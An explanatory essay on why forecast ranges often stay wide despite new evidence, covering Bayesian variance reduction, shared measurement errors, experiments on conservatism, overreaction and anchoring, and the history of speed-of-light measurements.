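# Why wide forecast ranges persist when new evidence arrives

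## When new evidence should narrow a range

Forecasters often give a range instead of a single number. A common choice is the 80% range, which runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to their 90th, meaning they see a one in ten chance that the truth lies below the range and a one in ten chance that it lies above. Economists publish ranges for future inflation, physicists for measured constants, climate scientists for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, and AI researchers for the year in which machines will match people at some kind of work.

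Some forecast ranges hardly shrink as evidence comes in, though most people expect them to. The range for the climate's response to carbon dioxide stayed nearly the same for about forty years, even as new observations accumulated. Sometimes the reason is stubbornness, but a forecaster who reasons correctly can also see a great deal of data and end with almost the same range. A little arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens.

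A forecast range has a location (where its centre lies) and a width (how far it spreads), and evidence can change one without the other. A forecaster who replaces "2030 to 2050" with "2035 to 2055" has learned something, even though the range is still twenty years wide.

### Bayes' rule

Statisticians call the probability distribution that someone holds before a piece of evidence the prior, and the one they hold after it the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

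P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

How much new evidence should change a forecast depends on how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2003) give an example in *Solutions to some exercises from Bayesian Data Analysis, first edition*. Someone picks one of two coins at random; the first lands heads 60% of the time, the second 40%. Two spins both come up tails. The probability of two tails is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with the first coin and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the second, so the chance that it is the first coin drops from 50% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%.

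Noisier evidence should change a belief less. Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, considers an unknown that is either 0 or 1, and a reading that equals the unknown plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the reading is 0.73, a forecaster who began at 50-50 should lower the probability of 0 to 0.3%. If the standard deviation is ten times larger, the same reading should lower it only to 48.6%, a change too small to notice in a published forecast.

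The prior also matters. Someone who began 99.99% sure of the value 0 would still be 97% sure of it after the precise reading. Brody argues from cases like this that an extreme prior hardly shifts under correct updating even when the evidence favours the other side, so some apparent confirmation bias is compatible with Bayes' rule. How quickly data outweighs a less extreme prior depends on how many observations the prior is worth. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new set of test tasks from at most 31 observed outcomes. Their prior is worth two observations, so after 31 outcomes it carries 2/33 of the weight in the estimate, about 6%. A prior worth 32 observations would still carry about half. When they reran the same data with that heavier prior, the predictions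 were worse.

For quantities on a continuous scale, the calculation is simplest with normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The posterior's precision is the sum of the prior's and the data's, and its mean is the average of the prior and data means, weighted by their precisions (Cook, 2026, *Posterior variance*). In another exercise from Gelman and colleagues, the prior for an unknown average has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 40. Ten readings, each with a standard deviation of 20, average 150. The posterior has a mean of 150.7 and a standard deviation of 6.25, so it depends almost entirely on the data.

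Weak evidence should narrow a range only slowly. Suppose a forecaster's prior has a standard deviation of 1, and each year brings one independent reading with a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster's standard deviation should fall to 0.95 after one year, 0.80 after five, and 0.69 after ten. After five years the range is a fifth narrower, which is exactly what the evidence justifies, but a casual reader who compared the two forecasts might report that nothing had changed.

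### Narrower on average, but not every time

The general statement behind these sums is the law of total variance. For an unknown quantity θ and some data that have yet to arrive,

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | data)] + Var(E[θ | data])

The left side is the variance of the prior. The first term on the right is the average variance that will remain after the data arrive, and the second is the variance of the central estimate across possible results. A variance cannot be negative, so the average remaining variance cannot exceed the prior variance. The two are equal only if no possible result would shift the central estimate.

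The law describes an average over possible results, but a single result can widen the range. For example, a belief about a success rate can be written as a Beta distribution, a standard family for unknown proportions. Beta(9,1) roughly represents the belief of someone who has seen nine successes and one failure. Each further success adds 1 to the first number, and each further failure adds 1 to the second.

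| Belief | Mean | Variance | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9,1), before the trial | 0.90 | 0.0082 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Beta(10,1), after one success | 0.91 | 0.0069 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Beta(9,2), after one failure | 0.82 | 0.0124 | 0.66 to 0.95 |

A failure would raise the variance by half, from 0.0082 to 0.0124, while a success would lower it to 0.0069. The forecaster gives failure only a 10% chance, so the expected variance after one more trial is 0.9 × 0.0069 + 0.1 × 0.0124 = 0.0074, which is lower than at the start.

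The variance of a Beta belief is m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1), where a and b are its two numbers and m is its mean. Every trial increases the denominator a little, which lowers the variance. But a surprising outcome also moves the mean towards one half, where m(1 − m) is largest, and early on this can be enough to raise the variance overall. Cook (2026) proves in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that an outcome can raise the variance only if the forecaster thought its odds were worse than 2 to 1 against. The effect of one such surprise can outlast several further trials. A reader's comment under *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) describes a forecaster who starts with no idea of a success rate and sees three successes followed by three failures. After the three successes, the variance is 2/75 and the forecaster puts the odds of a failure at 4 to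 1 against, so the first failure raises the variance. The next two failures lower it, but only to 2/72, which is still higher than it was before the first failure.

In the normal model with a known noise level, every reading narrows the range. As Cook points out, an unlikely reading moves the central estimate further, but the variance falls by the same amount whatever the reading is. A forecaster can therefore calculate in advance how much a given number of measurements should narrow the range. This makes the model a useful benchmark but perhaps a misleading one, since few real forecasters know how noisy their evidence is. If they are unsure, an extreme reading also suggests that the readings are noisier than they thought, and the range can widen. Jonathan Rougier, commenting on Cook's post, describes a more extreme case in which a forecaster is 99% sure that a reading comes from a process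 with a high average and little spread, and leaves 1% for a process with a low average and a large spread. One low reading shifts most of the belief to the second process, and the uncertainty rises sharply.

The law guarantees that the variance will fall on average only when the average is taken using the forecaster's own probabilities. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning in changing environments, claims that the fall holds whatever process generates the data, but that claim is too strong for a Beta belief. If the true success rate in the example above were 0.5, the expected variance after one trial would be 0.0096, higher than at the start. So a forecaster whose range keeps widening has probably been too confident. A range may also stay the same for years because accumulating data narrow it while surprises widen it by revealing how little the forecaster knew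 at first.

The law also links the width of a range to how far its central estimate moves. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of an estimate's squared changes, and show that for a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. In the Beta example, the mean goes from 0.90 to 0.91 with probability 0.9 and to 0.82 with probability 0.1. The average squared change is about 0.00074, which before rounding exactly equals the prior variance minus the expected posterior variance.

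Comparing how far the centre of a forecast range has moved with how much the range has narrowed gives a rough check on any published series of forecasts. If neither has changed much, this is consistent, and the forecaster may have received little information. If the centre moves a lot for years while the width stays the same, the forecasts are harder to justify, at least when they all concern one fixed quantity. The check works on averages, so it needs many revisions before it shows much.

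### Errors that measurements share

Textbook examples usually assume that measurement errors are independent, so the errors cancel and the standard error of an average (the standard deviation of its error) falls with the square root of the number of measurements. Real measurements tend to share an instrument, a reference value or a theoretical assumption, and averaging does not reduce an error that is common to all of them.

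Suppose each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, and all of them share one error with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the average of n measurements is then 4/n + 1. The standard error is 1.41 with 4 measurements and 1.02 with 100. Twenty-five times as much data narrows the range by a little over a quarter, and more of the same data cannot bring the standard error below 1.

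Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones. In the illustration, 100 measurements are worth about 4.8 independent measurements of the same individual accuracy, and an infinite number would be worth 5. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each additional source can decrease very rapidly, so the loss can set in early.

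A forecaster who overlooked the error shared by all 100 measurements would compute a standard error of 0.2 instead of 1.02 and publish a range about five times too narrow, so the range should stay wide in this case. The kind of new evidence can also matter more than the amount. Another 100 measurements by the same method would reduce the standard error from 1.02 to 1.01. If they came from an unrelated method with its own shared error of the same size, they would reduce it to 0.72.

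### Forecasts built from several unknowns

Many forecasts combine several uncertain inputs, and new data often concern only one of them. The variances of independent inputs add, so the input with the largest variance contributes most to the total, and removing the uncertainty in a smaller one narrows the range less than one might expect.

Suppose a made-up forecast of a waiting time has a median of 6 years, and the logarithm of the waiting time is the sum of two independent unknowns with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Logarithms suit waiting times because the uncertainty is usually multiplicative, meaning the wait may be twice or half as long as expected. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, which is 1, and the 80% range runs from 1.7 to 21.6 years.

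If research settles the second unknown completely, at the value the forecaster thought most likely, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8, and the range is still 2.2 to 16.7 years. Real research usually achieves far less. If it only halved the uncertainty about the second unknown, the range would be 2.0 to 17.9 years.

The result can look even odder if the second unknown turns out higher than expected, say by one standard deviation. The median then moves to 10.9 years and the range becomes 3.9 to 30.5 years. The range is still a fifth narrower on the logarithmic scale, but in years it has grown from about 20 to about 27. Ranges with a long upper tail often behave like this. According to another comment under Cook's post, a small revision towards the longer tail raises the variance, and one in the other direction lowers it. Forecasts of dates nearly always have the long tail on the late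 side, so evidence of delay tends to leave them wide in years. One such piece of evidence is that the event has not happened yet, which removes the earliest part of the range but leaves the late tail.

Sometimes the part of the uncertainty that new data do not reduce is chance variation. Gelman and colleagues extend their exercise about the unknown average by asking for two 95% ranges, one for the average and one for the next single reading. The range for the average is 138 to 163 with 10 readings and 146 to 154 with 100, about a third as wide. The range for the next reading only goes from 110 to 192 to 111 to 189. Individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 20 however well anyone knows their average, so the 90 extra readings barely help to predict the next one.

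*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a deliberately simple model and finds that future observations will narrow estimates of near-term warming disproportionately faster than estimates of eventual, long-run warming.

### When the model may be wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the forecaster's model is correct about the noise level of the readings, the constant success rate, and the independence of the errors. A model is misspecified when the process that generates the data is not among the possibilities it allows. Misspecification can make a forecast range too narrow or too wide.

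A forecaster who doubts the model should learn less from the data than the model implies, though a colleague who trusts the model will think the forecaster is slow to learn. In the earlier example of 100 measurements, if the official model assumes only independent errors, the standard error is 0.2. If the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the measurements also share an error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises to 0.49. The measurements can't show whether this shared error exists, because it would shift them all together without changing their scatter.

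A forecaster who trusts a wrong model can also narrow a range too far. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends a 1960s result by the statistician Robert Berk. It shows that when every available hypothesis is false, the posterior still concentrates, under fairly general conditions, on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The range shrinks just as it would if one of them were right. Nassar and colleagues simulated an example in which a success rate swung between 0.2 and 0.8. They gave the outcomes to a standard Bayesian learner whose model assumed a constant rate. The learner settled on the long-run average with an extremely small variance and failed to follow the swings.

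A narrow range is not proof of knowledge. Ergun and colleagues give this warning about their own method, whose posterior treats all the tasks in a test as interchangeable even though some are plainly harder than others. Bayes' rule itself may not be the best policy for a learner with a wrong model. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who work in Berk's setting, identify a mechanism by which departing from the rule may help. For most purposes the rule remains the standard for judging a revision, but the judgment depends on whose model is used.

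### Three explanations for a range that persists

When a range stays wide after years of new data, the first thing to check is whether the data were informative enough to narrow it. They may be noisy compared with what the forecaster already knew, or about equally probable whichever value in the range is true. In either case, the posterior should resemble the prior. A rough test is to estimate how probable the data would be if the true value were at the bottom of the range, and how probable if it were at the top. If the two probabilities are close, the data give little reason to narrow the range.

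A range can also stay wide when the data are plentiful and precise, because the model includes something the data do not inform, such as a shared error or a second unknown. One can check this by fixing the suspected part at a single value and seeing how much the range narrows. In the waiting-time illustration, fixing the larger unknown at its most likely value would leave a range of 2.8 to 12.9 years, while fixing the smaller one would leave 2.2 to 16.7 years. The model's structure explains why such a range stays wide but does not necessarily justify it, because somebody chose how much uncertainty to give the part the data do not inform, and may have chosen badly.

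The remaining explanation is faulty updating. Forecasters may revise less than Bayes' rule requires, which is called conservatism in the older experimental literature, or they may keep later estimates too close to an initial number, which psychologists call anchoring. Augenblick and Rabin show that underreaction to evidence leaves a forecaster with too little movement and too little certainty, which is how a persistent range looks from outside. But it would be rash to presume underreaction, because they found the opposite fault in the probabilities that more than three thousand volunteers gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, those probabilities moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty warranted.

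A single series of tiny revisions doesn't prove that a forecaster updates too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe should raise his chances slightly, so an observer who reasons perfectly can go from 50% to certainty through revisions too small to notice. Showing that someone updates too little requires either many of their forecasts or a problem where the correct revision is already known.

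## Experiments on how people revise estimates

In the 1960s, psychologists used bags of poker chips to give people problems with a known correct answer. The experimenter told a participant that one bag held mostly red chips and another mostly blue ones. The experimenter then picked a bag at random, drew chips from it one by one, and asked how likely it was to be the mostly red bag.

In the standard version, one bag is 70% red, the other is 30% red, and each chip goes back in before the next draw. Suppose 12 draws produce 8 red chips and 4 blue ones. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the blue chips cancel four of the reds, leaving a surplus of four. The odds on the mostly red bag are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. People typically estimate between 0.7 and 0.8.

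A single red chip should raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Someone who answers 0.7 after all 12 draws has revised only as much as one red chip justifies, although the draws included four more red chips than blue. An answer of 0.8 reflects the evidence of about 1.6 chips. These answers fit a rule of thumb from the period, that people need between two and five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. People also stay too uncertain. The variance of a yes-or-no belief with probability p is p(1 − p), which should fall here from 0.25 to 0.03, but an answer of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.19.

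*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on problems of this kind. Participants usually revised their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes. The shortfall did not depend on the prior probabilities and stayed constant as data accumulated. It was smaller when each chip carried less information about the bag. Participants learned more when their answers earned them money.

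### Rival explanations of conservatism

In 1968, Ward Edwards offered three explanations for why people revise their estimates too little. They may misjudge how much evidence a single chip provides, they may judge each chip correctly but combine the chips badly, or the experiment itself may produce the effect by confusing them with a complex task full of explicit numbers. Corner, Harris and Hahn review these and several other explanations in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (2010), including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's suggestions that people cling to their initial beliefs and dislike using the ends of a response scale. In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (1969), Du Charme attributed the effect to how people report their beliefs, which would mean they may hold roughly the right belief but report a less extreme one.

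Several of these explanations predict different errors but are hard to separate in practice. People who misjudge single chips should go wrong after the first draw. People who combine chips badly should get the first answer about right and then lag behind on later ones. People who avoid extreme answers should go wrong only when the correct probability is close to 0 or 1. These predictions overlap because long runs of chips also push the correct answer to an extreme. According to a 1994 review that Corner and colleagues cite, nobody had definitively established what causes conservatism. Lola Lopes reduced it in 1987 by asking participants to say first which way a piece of evidence pointed, and only then how strongly.

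Corner and colleagues argue that conservatism may be reasonable when participants don't fully trust the experimenter. In the classic experiments the draws often weren't random, because the experimenter could feel which chip was which and choose the colour. Participants couldn't check this, but anyone who had been deceived in an earlier experiment had reason to be suspicious. In the proposed model, the participant sees only the experimenter's report of a draw. The less reliable the report, the less it should shift the odds, so conservatism follows from Bayes' rule. Corner and colleagues say that simulations with this model capture the major effects in the literature.

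Suppose a participant distrusts the draws and thinks that one chip in five is equally likely to be red or blue, whichever bag is in use. The probability of seeing red is then 0.66 with the mostly red bag and 0.34 with the other. In the standard problem, this participant's correct answer falls only from 0.97 to 0.93. To bring it down to 0.75, the participant would have to think that about two-thirds of the chips were uninformative. It seems unlikely that most people were so suspicious, so distrust probably accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

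Caution is easier to justify outside the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that someone who overlooks the dependence between pieces of data will probably arrive at odds that are too extreme. Someone who treats doubtful data as reliable will also overestimate the odds. Both situations are very common in ordinary life. A habit of revising less than the textbook rule requires may therefore protect people against these errors, even if it makes their estimates somewhat less accurate in chip-drawing experiments, where the data are reliable.

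### Overreaction to weak evidence

For decades, results from the chip experiments consistently seemed to show that people underreact, but nearly all of the experiments used strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) cite a literature survey covering 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers. In every treatment where participants saw a single draw from one of two bags with mirror-image colour mixes, the more common colour made up at least 60% of the bag.

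Augenblick and colleagues repeated the experiment, adding much weaker evidence. They recruited 500 people online and showed them one card from a green or a purple deck, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose the deck with equal probability. The majority suit made up between 50.5% and 95.3% of a deck, and the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the ratio awkward to work out. Participants then stated the probability of each deck, and accurate answers improved their chance of a large bonus.

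The strength of a card, S, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the card should multiply the odds. From each answer, Augenblick and colleagues worked out the strength that the participant had in effect given to the card. On average, the answers followed this curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, both numbers would be 1. The table converts the curve back into probabilities.

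| Majority suit's share of the deck | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Weight given to the card (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

People overreacted to a card when the majority suit made up less than about 64% of the deck and underreacted when it made up more. Estimating a probability at 0.52 instead of 0.51 is a negligible mistake if it happens once, but someone who makes it with every piece of news will change their beliefs much more than the evidence justifies.

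Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. That value is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. The results are consistent with this explanation. Nearly all the participants revised their estimates in the right direction, and the pattern was stronger among people who gave more erratic answers or scored worse on a short reasoning test. It was also stronger in the early rounds, when participants had less practice.

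The results also help to assess the older explanations. Bad combining can't explain why people underreact to a single strong card, because there is nothing to combine. Distrust and a dislike of extreme answers can't explain why they overreact to a weak one, since both would keep answers closer to 0.5. But bad combining does seem to explain most of the gap between the typical answer to the standard chip problem and the correct answer of 0.97. That problem uses 70% bags, and people read a single card from a 70% deck almost correctly. If they read all 12 chips as the curve predicts and combined them perfectly, they would answer 0.96. The comparison is rough, because the participants and procedures differed. In a separate treatment, however, Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several draws than to one draw of the same total strength.

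A second card experiment, with another 500 people and unequal starting probabilities, gave much the same pattern. So did a more natural task, in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events, which are weak evidence of who will win, about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

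Nobody knows the correct probabilities in a real market, so Augenblick and colleagues tested market data by comparing how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, the check described in the previous section. In more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events, the probabilities implied by betting prices moved too much early in a game and mostly too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index imply probabilities for its future level, and these also moved too much until roughly ten trading days before the options expired. The markets show the same pattern as the experiments but are weaker evidence, because market prices reflect more than beliefs and other biases can also produce excess movement.

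People therefore underreact to strong evidence but not to weak evidence. Long-range forecasters mostly receive weak evidence, since one year's news is rarely very informative about an outcome decades away. If they behave like the card players, the centre of their range should move too much while its width hardly changes. A forecast in which neither changes needs a different explanation. The forecasters may be ignoring weak news, whereas the theory assumes that people pay attention to it. Or they may be unsure whether the news should raise or lower their estimate, in which case Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay too close to their earlier beliefs.

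How people react to evidence also depends on the kind of question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) compares two tasks in the same information environment. People underreacted when they had to infer an underlying state, such as which bag is in use, and overreacted when they had to revise a forecast. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split in the wider literature, with underreaction predominating in inference experiments and overreaction in surveys of economic and financial forecasts, especially at long horizons. People underreact more when the series is persistent, meaning that changes in it tend to last. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) derives overreaction from limited attention and imprecise thinking, and predicts it where the environment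 is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes most long-range forecasting fairly well. People may still underreact in a particular forecast, but the chip experiments alone are a poor reason to assume that they will.

### Anchoring on an irrelevant number

People can also stay too close to a number that carries no information at all. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for an estimate. Participants who had seen the number 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who had seen 65 gave 45%. The 20-point difference between the estimates was more than a third of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.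 Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust away from it but stop too soon. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 was 512, and for the same numbers in descending order it was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

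Later researchers have kept adjustment as the explanation for some kinds of anchor but not all. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that people adjust from starting points they supply themselves, for instance when they work forward from 1776 to the year of George Washington's election. For anchors supplied by someone else, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that the comparison itself biases the estimate. Someone who considers whether the true figure could be 65 thinks of reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their estimate.

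The basic anchoring effect has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found large effects on all four. The questions were about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Anchoring seems less dependable for the prices people will accept or pay. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a well-known experiment on such prices, also in 2014, and found a much smaller effect than the original.

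Published forecasts are made under very different conditions from these experiments. The participants mostly knew little about the subject and answered within moments of seeing the anchor. A forecaster's previous estimate, unlike a number spun on a wheel, summarizes real evidence and deserves some weight. Some have claimed that climate scientists are anchored to earlier estimates. To establish this for any group of experts, a critic would need to show that they gave the old figure more weight than the information behind it justified.

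### How much people narrow their ranges

In most of these experiments, people give only a single number, so the results reveal little about how wide a revised range should be. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (Kim, Kayongo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that also collected ranges, with 4,800 people in the United States. Half were asked what share of residents in assisted-living centres have dementia, and half were asked what share of American adults want third-trimester abortion to be illegal in all circumstances. Two-thirds of the participants began by giving a best guess and a range around it. Everyone then saw a survey result, which was 42% for dementia and 37% for abortion, from a sample of either 158 or 5,208 people. After seeing it, they all gave a best guess and a range.

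Kim and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to each person's first range and added the survey's counts to it, which gave them a correct posterior for each person. They also varied how they presented the survey. Some participants saw only the percentage and the sample size, and others saw a shaded 95% interval. Two more groups saw the interval with either a sentence comparing the amount of information in the survey with the amount in their own first range, or a picture of their correct posterior.

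Participants estimated the centre fairly well, and the most common result was within two percentage points of the Bayesian answer. They did worse on width. In every dataset, most of them ended up with a variance 10 to 50% above the Bayesian one. The width of a range depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so their ranges were only about 5 to 22% too wide. For example, someone who begins with a rough belief, Beta(2,10), and learns that 66 of 158 residents have dementia should have an 80% range of 35% to 45%. With a variance 50% too high, the range would be 34% to 46%.

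People's errors leaned more consistently towards too little certainty when they saw more data. About 30% of those who saw the small survey became more certain than they should have under Bayes' rule, compared with fewer than 17% of those who saw the large one. Kim and colleagues connect this with the idea from behavioural economics that people expect a survey's error to be fairly large and about the same at any sample size. Someone who thinks this way will learn too little from a large sample, and the shortfall will grow with the sample size.

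The 10 to 50% figure may not capture all of the error. Kim and colleagues also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which averaged about 11 for the small surveys and 50 for the large ones. A variance 50% too high would by itself add less than 0.1, so some participants must have had badly placed centres or much wider ranges. With a sample of 5,208, the correct range is so narrow that even a centre a few points off counts as a large error.

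Distrust may again justify some of this, because the Bayesian benchmark assumes that the survey is trustworthy. Participants stuck to their first beliefs more often on abortion than on dementia, and a separate panel had judged the abortion figures more likely to be manipulated. The picture of the correct posterior helped participants place the centre of their range, but neither kind of help clearly improved the width, even when participants could see the correct width. Some of them may have understood the picture but not believed it.

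### Why initial ranges are usually too narrow

The best-known finding about ranges is that they are far too narrow, so it may seem odd that people end up with ranges that are too wide. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy called excessive narrowness overprecision and distinguished it from two other kinds of overconfidence, overrating one's own performance and overrating it compared with other people's.

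Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa measured overprecision at Harvard in the late 1960s by asking students for ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time. The truth fell outside the ranges roughly 40% of the time instead of 2%. After seeing their results, the students gave wider ranges on new questions, but the truth still fell outside about 20% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed overly narrow ranges to anchoring. They argued that people choose a 90th percentile by starting from their best guess and don't move far enough up. If so, asking for a best guess should make ranges narrower. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared different ways of asking and found that people were less overconfident when they gave a middle estimate as well as the two ends. So anchoring on the best guess is probably not the main cause. Soll and Klayman also found that some ranges were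 only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Ranges can be too narrow at the start and still narrow too slowly, because researchers judge the two errors by different standards. They measure overprecision, the first error, by counting how often ranges contain the true value. Kim and colleagues assessed the second error by comparing each revised range with the one Bayes' rule gives from the person's own starting range, whether or not that starting range was justified.

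One person can make both errors. Suppose that all distributions are normal and that someone's knowledge of a quantity justifies a standard deviation of 10, but they state 5. A measurement then arrives with a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule would give a new standard deviation of 3.5 starting from the stated 5, or 4.5 starting from the justified 10. If the person revises to 4, their variance is 28% higher than their stated starting point implies, which is well inside the band that Kim and colleagues found, but their range is still narrower than their knowledge justifies. An observer who saw only the published ranges might accuse this person of underreaction and urge them to narrow the range further, which would move it further from the justified 4.5.

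The advice would be sound if the measurement were much better. If the measurement's standard deviation were 1, the starting range would hardly matter, and the correct final standard deviation would be about 1 from either starting range. A person whose final variance was the same 28% too high would end up with a standard deviation of 1.1, and that range really is too wide.

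## Measured physical constants: early values that persisted

A range can also narrow too soon. For more than a century, physicists have published values for constants such as the speed of light, each with a stated error, and better measurements later showed how far off the old values were. Most of these errors are standard deviations, so an 80% range extends 1.28 stated errors on either side of the value.

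Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined old measurements and recommended values and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They used a surprise index, the percentage of results that fall outside an earlier 98% range, or more than about 2.3 standard deviations from the earlier value. The index should be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put Henrion and Fischhoff's results at about 10 to 40%, though other accounts of the paper give figures from 7% to 57%. All of these figures are above 2%, so even physicists with good instruments gave ranges that were too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision.

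### The speed of light, 1935 to 1957

In the 1920s, Albert Michelson timed light between two mountains in California. Time magazine reported his average as 186,284.45 miles a second, or about 299,796 km/s. That is about 3 km/s above the exact value of 299,792.458 km/s listed in The Physics Hypertextbook's *Physical Constants*. He built a mile-long vacuum tube for greater precision but died before the work was finished. His collaborators Francis Pease and Fred Pearson took almost 3,000 readings and in 1935 published a value 18 km/s too low.

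Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces the measurements that followed. The last column of the table compares each value with today's.

| Year | Measurement or recommendation | Value (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from today's value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Pease and Pearson, rotating mirror | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 too low |
| 1937 | Anderson, electro-optical shutter | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 too low |
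| 1940 | Hüttel, electro-optical shutter | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 too low |
| 1941 | Anderson, repeated | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 too low |
| 1942 | Birge, recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 too low |
| 1947 | Essen, cylindrical resonator | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 too high |
| 1949 | Bergstrand, electro-optical shutter | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 too high |
| 1949 | Aslakson, radar | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | less than 0.1 too low |
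| 1950 | Bergstrand, repeated | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 too high |
| 1957 | Official value | 299,792.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 too high |

All four early measurements were too low, by 16 to 22 km/s. Most were reasonably close given their stated errors, and only Pease and Pearson's missed by more than 2.3 times its stated error. But the four agreed with one another to within 5 km/s. If their stated errors had been correct and independent, four measurements would agree this closely only about once in a hundred times.

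Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, took the agreement among measurements of the speed of light as a sign of accuracy. His 80% range ran from 299,771 to 299,781 km/s, and today's value is 11 km/s above the top of it. He had suggested the same value with the same error in 1934, so eight years of new measurements left his range unchanged.

The correction came partly from wartime radar. British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that Birge's value for the speed of light gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when using an American radar system for surveying. He checked the devices and calculations for faults, and only as a last resort worked out what speed would give the right distances. The Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and Mary Jane Camplair's calculation there implied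 almost the same speed, 299,792.3 km/s.

Some physicists still hesitated to accept the new results. A 1951 review recommended a value for the speed of light between the old results and the new ones, and in 1955 Scientific American's *The Speed of Light* raised the possibility that the speed itself had changed in the previous 20 years.

Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with narrowing shows that Birge's range fitted later evidence badly. Between his 1942 recommendation and the official value of 1957, the centre moved by 16.5 km/s, or about 272 when squared, while the variance fell by only about 16. One revision can't prove much by this test, but a shift that large would be very unlikely if the first range had reflected the true size of the errors.

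### Errors outside the stated range

Pease and Pearson's readings had a standard deviation of about 13.3 km/s. If the errors in all 3,000 readings had been independent, the standard error of the average would have been about 0.24 km/s, and today's value would lie about 76 standard errors from that average. Nobody claimed such precision, and Pease and Pearson themselves reported an average deviation of 11 km/s. Birge later divided the readings into a sharply peaked group he considered good and a flatter group he considered bad, and based his error of 6 km/s on the good ones. If he had used the spread of all the readings, today's value would have been less than 1.5 times his stated error away.

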